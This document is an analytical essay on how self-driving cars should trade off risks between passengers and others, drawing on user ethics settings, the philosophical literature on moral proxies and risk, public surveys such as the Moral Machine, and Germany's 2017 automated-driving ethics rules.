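Owners of some cars can already choose how to trade speed against caution. Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles for a driver-assistance system. In Sloth, the car stays under the speed limit. In Mad Max, it drives faster and changes lanes more often than in Hurry, the next profile down. Owners could also set a maximum speed until Tesla removed that setting in 2025, and the company has no plans to restore it, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). The outlet also reports that Tesla is now training the software to suit the preferences of the people in the car. Because the profiles change from one update to the next, some owners complain that Standard is too fast, while others have found their cars driving below the limit in Mad Max.

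The people in a faster car get all the saved time, but they share the danger with everyone around them. Regulators have responded to this in different ways. When Tesla's Mad Max mode appeared in October 2025, the US road-safety agency said the human behind the wheel was fully responsible, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Sweden has warned the European Union not to approve Tesla's FSD system unless it stops letting cars exceed speed limits, as InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* reports.

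A driverless car might infer what its passengers want from what they say and do. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026), which presents a dataset for training such systems, warns that the resulting models may work better for some passengers than for others, and that mistakes could harm vulnerable passengers most. A system that aims to follow everyone's preferences equally can therefore still serve some people worse.

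The best-known argument for letting users decide is about car crashes. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Jason Millar, who teaches robot ethics, describes the tunnel problem. You are alone in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. A child runs across the road and trips in front of the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

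Millar asks who should decide, and compares the driver's position to a patient's. Doctors may not impose chemotherapy or resuscitation on someone who refuses it, because decisions about the end of a person's life belong to that person. A designer who settles the tunnel problem for every driver would be guilty of "paternalism by design". If drivers could choose for themselves, a very old driver might always choose to hit the wall, and a devoted animal lover might do so even to spare a deer. Millar would require designers to get consent only for choices that are serious enough, as in medicine.

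Millar's comparison with patients who refuse treatment fits the old driver, who gives up her own life, but not a driver who chooses to hit the child, since no patient may refuse someone else's treatment for their own benefit. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. The driver has no right to choose the child's death, so Millar's argument supports a right to sacrifice oneself but not a right to be spared at someone else's expense.

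### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose a control with three main positions. In the altruistic position, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In the impartial position, it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. In the egoistic position, it saves its passengers. If the passengers are safe either way, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths among the people outside.

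Because real crashes involve probabilities, the user can also set the knob to any weight *x* between 0 and 1 for a passenger's life, which gives a stranger's life a weight of 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and picks the action with the lower score. Suppose that *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 per cent, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car, with *x* at 0.5, would still swerve.

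The table shows the maximum risk to the passenger that a car would accept to avoid certainly killing a pedestrian. This maximum is (1 − *x*)/*x*.

| Passenger's weight *x* | Passenger's life relative to a stranger's | Highest risk the car accepts for the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 1.0% |

At the last setting, the car would kill the pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2 per cent risk, which raises expected deaths from 0.02 to 1. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful. They want each legal system to set a limit on selfishness, and they would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the user if the knob allowed a setting beyond that limit.

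They also expect egoistic users to pay higher insurance premiums. A premium that matched the expected harm probably wouldn't deter anyone. If an egoistic setting caused one extra death a year for every ten million cars, and insurers valued that death at $9.4 million, each user would owe an extra 94 cents a year.

### One setting for everyone

If passengers choose their own cars' ethics settings, they may all end up less safe. Gogoll and Müller use this argument to defend a mandatory setting, and Bracanović describes it in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. In an invented example, every crash forces a car to kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. You are equally likely to be any of the three people. The table gives your risk of death in such a crash.

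| | Other people's cars minimise deaths | Other people's cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 33% | 100% |
| Your car protects you | 0% | 67% |

A car that protects you makes you safer whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses such a car, everyone's risk is 67 per cent, twice what it would be if all cars minimised deaths. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller expect even people who start with the unselfish setting to switch once they realise that selfish passengers are taking advantage of them. They propose that governments require every car to minimise harm to all the people affected.

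Thoma notes that such a rule need not override anyone's preferences, because each person would rather live under it than have everyone choose their own settings. She adds that a common driving style could also reduce congestion and emissions.

As in the two towns described earlier, people's interests diverge if some are passengers more often than others. If you are the passenger in a share *t* of your crashes, your risk is *t* when all cars minimise deaths and 1 − *t* when all cars protect their passengers. The mandatory setting is therefore better for you only if you are the passenger in less than half of your crashes, and it would be worse for someone who drives everywhere and rarely walks.

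Gogoll and Müller's argument also supports a weaker conclusion than they want. It counts against settings that favour the passenger, but not against user choice as such. A law could let people choose any setting from altruistic to impartial, but none that favours the passenger, and nobody could then gain by making others less safe.

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that I may presume a delivery driver agrees to bring me a pizza, but not that he agrees to let my car run him over so that it doesn't hit a truck. If I choose a selfish setting, I therefore use the driver merely as a means. With a mandatory setting, the state uses people in the same way and takes a grave moral decision away from those it concerns. A majority vote wouldn't help, since majorities can be wrong. Bracanović would give cars no rules for choosing one life over another.

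By the standard of the pizza example, though, reasonably presumed consent is enough. If a mandatory setting lowers someone's risk, presuming their consent seems reasonable. The objection is strongest on behalf of people whose risk the setting raises. But leaving the setting out doesn't protect them either, because the planner will still produce a path with someone in it.

Bracanović also argues that a mandatory setting could do harm by frightening people. If people knew that hospitals sometimes killed healthy visitors for their organs, they would stay away. Passengers might similarly avoid self-driving cars that could sacrifice them. This matters because self-driving cars could prevent many crashes. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a working paper from the economics network CESifo, uses a game-theoretic model to study the regulator's problem. In the model, minimising harm in each crash makes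 people less willing to adopt the cars, which leaves more human drivers on the road.

Even a slight reluctance to use impartial cars could cancel their safety benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that there would be 100 deaths a year if everyone drove, 20 if everyone used self-driving cars that protected their passengers, and 18 if everyone used impartial ones. If 80 per cent of people adopt the passenger-protecting cars and the rest drive, there are 36 deaths. Impartial cars would need about 78 per cent adoption to do as well, so a drop of more than about two percentage points would cancel their benefit. This is a reason to find out how buyers would really behave before making a setting compulsory, but it does not give passengers a claim to priority. It also no longer applies if regulators can persuade people to buy impartial cars in some other way, such as by subsidising them.

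### Whom the system acts for

Letting users choose a machine's settings assumes that the machine acts for its user. Thoma calls the question of whom it acts for the **moral proxy problem**. A machine might stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver or a rescue coordinator, or for those who control many machines, such as designers and regulators. Thoma argues that the answer affects how the machine should handle risk.

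In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. Going to the second would save more lives on average, 1.5 against 1. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would still choose the first, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

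A designer makes this choice for every case the software will handle. Across 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5 per cent. Caution that seems reasonable in one case will therefore almost certainly save fewer people when applied to all 100.

The number of repetitions needed depends on how good the gamble is. Thoma also considers a version in which the team has only a 34 per cent chance of saving the three. Over a hundred cases, the gamble then saves 102 people on average, but there is about a 46 per cent chance that it saves fewer than the certain rescue would. That chance falls to 1 per cent only after roughly 27,000 cases. A manufacturer with a large fleet might face that many cases, but a single city's rescue service might not.

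In her other example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills two people in a car behind. Its own passenger is safe either way. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Someone who prefers to stay in lane must regard two deaths together as more than three times as bad as one.

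Thoma thinks that if the car acts for its user, it should follow the user's attitude to risk, perhaps through a setting. The designer must then accept more deaths overall. If the car acts for society, it should ignore users' attitudes to risk, and users may have to live with choices they would never have made. A machine cannot do both. A common rule would not solve the problem as it would in a prisoner's dilemma, because a cautious user has no reason to agree to the gamble. Thoma thinks the right answer may depend on the context.

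In both examples, the person being cautious is in no danger. Suppose the rescue centre must choose between one person at the first accident and three at the second, and none of the four knows which accident they are in. Each has a one-quarter chance of survival if the team goes to the first and a three-eighths chance if it goes to the second. People who care only about surviving would want the team to gamble on the second accident, even if the case arose just once. A coordinator's or passenger's unease about gambling with other people's lives is a weak reason to lower those people's chances.

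When a risk falls on the person whose preference is in question, that person's perspective is more convincing than the designer's. Suppose a thousand paralysed patients all think life with paralysis is 60 per cent as good as life in full health, but dislike risk so much that they would refuse a cure with a 30 per cent chance of killing them. If a life in full health counts as one unit of welfare, operating on all of them would produce about 700 units, and leaving them paralysed would produce 600. The designer can rely on the higher total because the operation is repeated many times. But the robot should leave the patients paralysed, because each would have the operation only once, and about 300 would die in it against their wishes.

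Often the person's preferences are unknown. For such cases, Thoma mentions the principle of adopting the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This default can lower average utility. If half of all unconscious patients are like X and half are like Y, never operating gives them an average utility of 0.6, and always operating gives them 0.7, because operating on an X loses 0.1 while failing to operate on a Y loses 0.3.

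### Minimising harm as people perceive it

People's feelings about risk also depend on how they perceive probabilities. Weighting functions like the one described earlier reflect a tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, ask how a policymaker would distribute a fixed amount of harm to minimise the total that people perceive. One function they use turns a probability *p* into:

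*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)<sup>α</sup>)

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more distortion. The table uses an α of 0.5 and shows one expected death divided equally among different numbers of people.

| People at risk | Each person's real risk | Each person's perceived risk | Total perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 43% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 33% | 35% | 1.05 |
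| 10 | 10% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 12% | 11.7 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that for one unit of harm, perceived harm under this function is lowest when two people have a 50 per cent risk each and everyone else has none, whatever the population size and the value of α. They also prove that for any weighting function of this shape, the distribution with the least perceived harm has at most one person whose risk is above zero but below the function's turning point, and everyone at or above that point has the same risk. The turning point for this function is about 37 per cent.

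This is because small risks seem smaller in total when one person bears them all. Two people who each face a 1 per cent risk perceive it as about 12 per cent, for a total of 23 per cent. If one of them faces a 2 per cent risk and the other none, the perceived total drops to 14 per cent. Above the turning point, equal shares seem less harmful.

Heidari and colleagues give the US military draft as a real example of this pattern. Men once spent the years between the ages of 18 and 26 uncertain whether they would be called up. The government later introduced priority groups by age, so some men knew they were more likely to be called up and others could worry less, although the army needed the same number of recruits. The researchers aim to explain such policies, not to recommend them.

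This would be an alarming rule for cars. In ordinary driving, everyone's risks add up to far less than 37 per cent, so the theorem implies that one person should bear all the risk. A planner that used the same measure to compare options with different totals would also accept more expected deaths. It would expose one pedestrian to a risk of 20 in 100,000 rather than two pedestrians to 5 in 100,000 each, which doubles the expected deaths. If the planner gave some people less weight than others, the risk would go to those with the least weight.

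The measure's ranking of policies also depends on whether it is applied to the risk of death or the chance of survival. In both cases, a coin toss between two people gets a total of 0.87 and a policy with a fixed victim gets a total of 1. The toss therefore seems less harmful when the measure is applied to the risk of death, but the fixed victim policy seems more beneficial when it is applied to the chance of survival. Sparing thousands of people years of worry counts in a policy's favour, but pedestrians cannot feel relieved by how a car has divided the danger if they don't know about it.

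### Volunteers and partial preferences

Some people would accept more risk for the sake of others, and a system can usually let them. Unlike an egoistic setting, an altruistic one moves risk towards the person who chose it. A system that follows this choice is still impartial, because anyone may make it.

An altruistic setting can still increase the total risk. With the knob at 0.4, a car would accept a 90 per cent risk to its passenger to remove a 61 per cent risk to a stranger. A volunteer might reasonably tell the car to put her in extra danger only when this lowers the total. She also cannot volunteer on behalf of a child in the back seat, so the setting should depend on who is in the car. If insurers charge less for altruistic settings, some passengers will choose them because they need the money, and the volunteers would then be disproportionately poor.

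Other preferences concern who gets hurt. Bracanović warns that people could use personal settings to act on their attitudes to race, sex, ethnicity or age. Summing everyone's preferences would let the same attitudes affect the decision even without personal settings. Suppose that a car must hit Ann or Bob, each of whom would lose 1 unit by dying, and that fifty neighbours who like Ann would each lose 0.03 units if she died. Ann's death then counts as 2.5 and Bob's as 1, so the car hits Bob because he is less popular. If the neighbours instead disliked people of Bob's religion, the sum could also favour hitting him.

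Cibinel avoids this by treating only self-interested preferences as legitimate inputs to a social choice, without assuming that people are in fact selfish. This would exclude the neighbours' wishes about Ann and Bob. The system can still respect the volunteer's wish, even though she is thinking of other people, because it doesn't have to add her concern for strangers to the strangers' own claims. It only has to let her give up part of her own claim, which she may do for any reason. A passenger may therefore tell the car to give her own risk half weight, but she may not do the same to Bob's.

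## What people want when asked

Most surveys about self-driving cars ask how a car should treat strangers, and people's answers depend heavily on which options the researchers offer. Few surveys ask people how much danger they would accept for themselves.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used a website to collect 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, a visitor saw 13 crashes in which a self-driving car was bound to kill someone, and chose whether the car would stay on course or swerve. The crashes varied in nine ways, including how many people would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers estimated how much each factor changed people's choices.

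The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, which means that visitors choosing between a young group and an old one spared the young about three times in four. Visitors also had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. Most visitors who gave their details were young, educated men, but none of the six personal characteristics the researchers examined reversed any preference. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones.

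The website did not let visitors answer that age should make no difference. Suppose half of them would always spare the young, and the other half think age is irrelevant and in effect pick at random. The young would then survive 75 per cent of the time and the old 25 per cent, a gap of 50 points, which is almost exactly what the website recorded. The result is compatible with half of the visitors rejecting age as a criterion.

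### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray tested what happens when people can decline to choose in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. In the first, people had to say which of two groups a car should kill. In the second, they could also say that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except whether to save more people or fewer.

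When forced to choose between men and women, nearly everyone leaned the same way. If people who consider sex irrelevant had picked at random, men and women would have fared about equally. A forced choice can therefore reveal a tie-breaker that people share but would not want a car to use.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in a published reply to Bigman and Gray that the word "kill" appears in the first two answers but not in the third. One could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status, but 53.1 per cent now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over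 people who broke it. On half of the questions, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to state their preferences after making their 13 decisions. For sex, fitness and social status, the most common answer was the midpoint, which meant treating both groups equally, although the same visitors' earlier choices had favoured people of high status. For age, most visitors still favoured the young. But each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices, so a visitor who had just spared several children had to move the age slider to choose equal treatment.

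In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die. The other also considered personal features, such as age, sex and status. Only about one person in ten chose the second car. This is strong evidence that people oppose using these personal features together, but respondents who wanted cars to spare children had to accept discrimination by sex and status too.

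### Random choice

A car can treat people equally only if someone specifies how, so other researchers asked about random choice. According to Paulo and colleagues, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021) that cars that deliberately kill members of one social group outrage even people who do not favour that group. Cars that choose their victims at random caused less outrage.

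*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) reports both real and hypothetical choices. Students at a German university earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some of them then had to cancel either one person's earnings or two other people's, or let a computer pick either option with equal probability. A second group made the same choice knowing that nobody would lose money. In a separate online survey, Americans decided whether an empty self-driving car should kill one pedestrian or two.

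| Decision | Participants | Harm one person | Choose at random | Harm two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings, imaginary loss | 52 | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Earnings, real loss | 50 | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Pedestrians' lives | 389 | 67.6% | 30.6% | 1.8% |

Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that random choice appeals more when the consequences are real, but with about 50 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The participants seem to have had moral reasons for choosing at random. When 72 other students rated the three choices, half of them gave the random choice the most points for morality, and 45.8 per cent gave the most to harming one person. In *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, an online survey of 330 people, respondents similarly considered random decisions the most just, although slightly more of them preferred decisions based on ethical rules.

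In the car case, choosing at random raises expected deaths from 1 to 1.5, and nearly a third of the Americans accepted this. They might have preferred a weighted lottery that gave the single pedestrian a smaller chance of survival, but that was not an option in the survey. People may also be less willing to toss a coin when more lives are at stake. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) cites a study of intensive care in which only 2 of 109 people chose to toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five.

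Another 372 Americans considered software that could send a specialist to only one of two Covid-19 patients. One was 50, with a 75 per cent chance of surviving if treated, and the other was 59, with an 85 per cent chance. A narrow majority, 51.1 per cent, wanted the software to choose at random, while 32 per cent would have saved the older patient, who was more likely to survive, and 16.9 per cent the younger one, who probably had more years to gain. Random choice may have been popular because neither patient was clearly the better choice. But the setting had also changed from a crash to a hospital, so the study cannot show which difference mattered.

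### Staying on course, choosing at random or alternating

Paulo and colleagues compared three rules that ignore who the victims are. On 27 November 2023, they recruited 102 people through Prolific, an online panel. Each person considered nine scenarios in which a car with faulty brakes had to kill either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Each pair appeared in three scenarios. The first two answers were always to kill one or the other, and the third was to follow one of the three rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

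| Scenarios | Chose the impartial rule |
|---|---|
| All nine | 68% |
| Rule was to stay on course | 76% |
| Rule was to choose at random | 67% |
| Rule was to alternate | 61% |
| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |

Paulo and colleagues think staying on course was the most popular rule because it involves no deliberate decision to kill a particular person. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), a review of earlier surveys, similarly reports that people want a car to stay in its lane and brake by default, even if another manoeuvre would be better overall. Yet staying on course was among the weakest preferences in the Moral Machine. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025), a laboratory study of 34 people that used the same forced-choice format, found a strong preference for saving more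 people and no significant preference for staying in lane. People may like the rule mainly because it avoids ranking the victims, and may give it up when swerving would save more lives.

Only 41 per cent chose an impartial rule when the victims differed in age, and the other 59 per cent wanted to save the child. With 102 participants, chance could shift that figure by up to about ten percentage points, which isn't enough to explain the difference from the earlier studies. Those studies also used different wording.

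| Wording of the impartial answer | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study: treat both groups' lives equally | 77% | 98% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study: decide whom to save and kill without considering the feature | 61% | 93% |
| Paulo and colleagues: stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41% | 90% |

Paulo and colleagues suggest that wording explains the gap, because people who agree to treat the young and old "equally" can decide for themselves what that means. Support for ignoring age falls by nearly half as the answer options become more specific, whereas support for ignoring sex hardly changes. The samples also differed, so wording may not fully explain the gap. Still, people's views in these surveys are clear about sex but not stable about age.

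### Everyday driving and people's own risk

In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys about a car that could save pedestrians by killing its own passengers. Krügel recounts in a 2024 dissertation that people thought it more moral to sacrifice the passengers, especially when this saved many pedestrians. They still thought so, though less strongly, when they imagined themselves or a relative in the car. But they did not want to buy such a car. Savulescu and colleagues report that willingness to buy, on a 100-point scale, was 50 for a car that would protect the buyer and the buyer's family and 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

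Krügel and Uhl found people more willing to accept danger when asked about ordinary driving. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other vehicles and had each person choose its position on a 99-step scale. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and a collision was least likely if the car drove in the middle. On average, people placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer occupants, accepting a higher chance of a collision so that any collision would be more likely to kill fewer people.

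People who imagined themselves in the self-driving car did much the same, although leaving the middle could only raise their own risk. In the researchers' regression, going from one occupant in each vehicle to five in one of them moved the car about nine steps if it was empty and about six if the respondent was inside, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cyclists got slightly more room than drivers, but not because they are easier to hurt, since every collision was fatal.

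The survey began with a representative sample of 4,104 people, but Krügel and Uhl kept only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly. The results therefore describe Germans who understood the task. In a follow-up with 108 of them, 92 per cent knew that the middle position was the safest for the car.

Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when they face a small risk than when they face certain death, as someone might enter a burning building to save a child if there were a chance of getting out alive. This is plausible, but they asked where a car should drive, not which car people would buy. The reluctance in 2016 was clearest when people thought about buying, so people who choose a generous position in a survey might still buy a car that protects them.

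*Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) proposes that cars could overcome this reluctance by choosing at random, because passengers would then keep some chance of survival. In a choice between one passenger and two pedestrians, a coin toss would give the passenger an even chance of surviving but raise expected deaths from 1 to 1.5.

People's point of view affects their choices even when they aren't buying anything. In a series of experiments in 2021, *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found that most people would sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian. As the number of passengers increased, more people would sacrifice the pedestrian, including people asked to imagine being the pedestrian. But people still somewhat favoured their own side, even when the numbers were most unequal.

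### Probabilities and shared harm

Krügel and Uhl also tested whether judgments about certain death carry over to risk, which Nyholm and Smids had doubted. In studies of 1,011 Americans, 92 per cent would divert a trolley that would otherwise kill five people so that it killed one instead. The share was 91 per cent when the five had a 1 per cent chance of escaping, and 49 per cent when they had an 80 per cent chance.

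At that point, both options result in one expected death, so people who count expected deaths and have no other reason to prefer either option would be expected to split evenly. Two groups with opposite views could also produce an even split. The results were almost the same when an empty self-driving car had to pass close to either five road workers or one, with at most a 1 per cent chance of an accident. Trolley surveys may therefore be less remote from ordinary driving than their critics suggest, at least for people who are not in danger themselves.

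Counting expected deaths is less popular when harm can be spread out. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (2026), 68 people chose between giving one person a large harm and giving each member of a group a smaller harm that added up to more. They chose to harm the group 59 per cent of the time. On average, they imposed about 68 more seconds of harm in total to avoid concentrating it on one person. This resembles preferring manoeuvre B, which has a higher total risk than A but a lower one for the most endangered person. The experiment did not involve cars, and 59 per cent is not far above half.

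### Changing the driver or the format

People may judge a machine differently from a human who does the same thing. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), participants found decisions less permissible overall when an AI system made them than when a human driver did. When the choice was between one pedestrian and two, they preferred saving two, whether the AI or the human decided. When it was between the driver and two pedestrians, they judged saving the pedestrians more permissible than saving the driver only when a human made the decision.

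Other details that don't affect who dies can change people's answers. In a survey by Krügel, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe, 1,138 Americans chose between two courses of action for a self-driving car. Their choices changed when only one course had the car stop after a fatal collision, call the police and record what had happened.

The format of a survey can reverse its result. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to judge minor traffic incidents, such as a parent speeding up to beat a red light on the way to school. About half read a description and the rest watched an animated video. On a ten-point scale, those who watched the video rated drivers who obeyed the rules 1.66 points higher than drivers who broke them, while those who read the text rated the drivers who obeyed 1.37 points lower than those who didn't. Avoiding a collision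 raised ratings by almost two points in the text but made no significant difference in the video.

The ethicists' preferred moral theories did not significantly affect their ratings. Cecchini and colleagues see this as a sign that experts could agree on how autonomous cars should behave. But they asked about human drivers, and the driver's character, such as whether the parent was caring or abusive, influenced the ratings most, so the results are little help in deciding how much room an autonomous car should leave a cyclist.

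### Whether the answers should guide programming

Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine experiment, wrote that policymakers need not follow the public, but that those who give children no priority should be ready to explain why and to face a backlash when a car kills a child. The philosopher John Harris called the experiment "useless". Savulescu and colleagues quote his view that letting individual preferences decide who lives and who dies is "outrageous in the extreme". This is a good objection to programming cars by opinion poll, which Awad and colleagues did not propose. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) defends such surveys as a way for a society to debate a technology before it arrives.

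Savulescu and colleagues would give public preferences some weight in policy but would not simply follow them. Some popular preferences are prejudices, and the strongest preferences differ between regions. In the mostly Asian group of countries, for example, sparing people who obeyed the law mattered more than sparing the young. But no moral theory is generally accepted, and most theories rest partly on philosophers' own intuitions, which can also be biased. In a democracy, public support also gives a policy some legitimacy.

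Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure with two main steps. Researchers first screen the survey data, discarding answers that depend on mood or wording, or that come from an unrepresentative group. Policymakers, with expert and public help, then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference has a strong claim to shape policy if several theories support it and no claim if they all reject it. Savulescu and colleagues apply the procedure to four preferences, using a version of Rawls's veil of ignorance for contractualism.

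| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Supports | Supports | Rejects |
| Save the younger person | Supports | Supports if the age gap is large | Rejects |
| Save women before men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Save non-disabled people first | Depends on how disability affects well-being | May support if the disability is very severe | Rejects |

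Savulescu and colleagues conclude that cars should take account of numbers and ignore sex, and that age and disability need more study. Disability shows why they want to filter people's preferences. In earlier research by one of them, participants consistently put non-disabled people first, even when the disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect ignorance about disabled people's lives.

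The first step should have excluded the preference for the young. Savulescu and colleagues considered the Moral Machine data robust, partly because visitors gave similar answers whether they saw pictures or read text. But this preference loses much of its support when people can choose equal treatment, so it depends on how researchers ask the question and should not yet count as a settled public view.

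The second step depends on which theories policymakers include and how they interpret them. Here, two of the three theories support counting lives, which overrides the Kantian objection. Savulescu and colleagues also say that few people would toss a coin between saving one life and saving five. But nearly a third of the Americans surveyed by Bodenschatz and colleagues were willing to toss a coin between one life and two. The public may therefore support counting lives without agreeing that the smaller group should have no chance of being saved.

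In the 2024 dissertation, Krügel argues more directly for asking the public. Being able to calculate a risk doesn't qualify engineers to decide whether other people should bear it, and road users should have a say because they have to live with the result. In an early version of the German survey, Krügel and Uhl suggested training driving software on the judgments of a representative sample, which they thought could be a way to build consensus.

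An average of people's answers does not show that they agree, however. If most respondents drive and few cycle, the average position could leave cyclists less room than they would accept. Asking everyone gives each person a say in how the car drives, but a representative sample will still contain few of the people whom a particular manoeuvre endangers most.

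## What the law forbids and permits

Germany and the European Union forbid driverless cars to choose between people by personal characteristics such as age, although survey respondents disagree about whether age should matter. They also forbid cars to put their passengers' lives ahead of other people's. Neither has a clear rule on whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting several. Their binding rules mostly concern emergencies. These rules apply to road vehicles, not dispatch software or medical robots.

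### The German ethics rules of 2017

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car industry representatives chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The commission published twenty rules in June 2017 (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). They are not law, but the federal government adopted an action plan to implement them that August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

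In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not, under the rule, sacrifice people who do not.

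The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries, since a car that hits one person to spare three does both. The commission's explanation is that the programmer chooses before anyone knows who the victims will be. At that point, minimising their number may be in everyone's interest, as compulsory vaccination can be even if the vaccine harms a few people. The commission thought such programming could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced every road user's risk "in equal measure".

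That condition is hard to meet. In the example of the three manoeuvres, moving from C to B lowers the passenger's risk by 3 per 100,000, the cyclist's by 2 and the pedestrian's by 1, so everyone gains, but not equally. The condition may require only that everyone gains, but moving from B to A would still fail, because it lowers the total risk while raising the pedestrian's. A rule of protecting the larger group would also fail in the two towns described earlier, because it would raise the risk to non-riders there.

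The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different if several people were already in imminent danger and the only question was how many to save. The mother and child described earlier are an example, since staying on course would kill both. But the members could not reach a consensus and recommended further study.

The commission also did not accept that passengers have a duty to die for others. But a car may not save its passengers by steering at someone uninvolved, a term the rules do not define. A sunbather in a park is clearly uninvolved, but the term is harder to apply to a pedestrian crossing the road, who is taking part in traffic but creates hardly any of its danger.

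Rule 5 does apply to everyday driving. It calls for cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Taken literally, this would forbid driving. The commission did not suggest how much delay, or how much risk to other people, is acceptable to reduce the risk to a cyclist.

### The hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting victims follows a court case about terrorism. A German law had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a passenger plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. On 15 February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down. It held that killing innocent passengers to save other people would treat them as mere objects and violate their human dignity, which the German constitution declares inviolable. According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023), most German legal scholars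 read this guarantee as a strict ban on offsetting lives.

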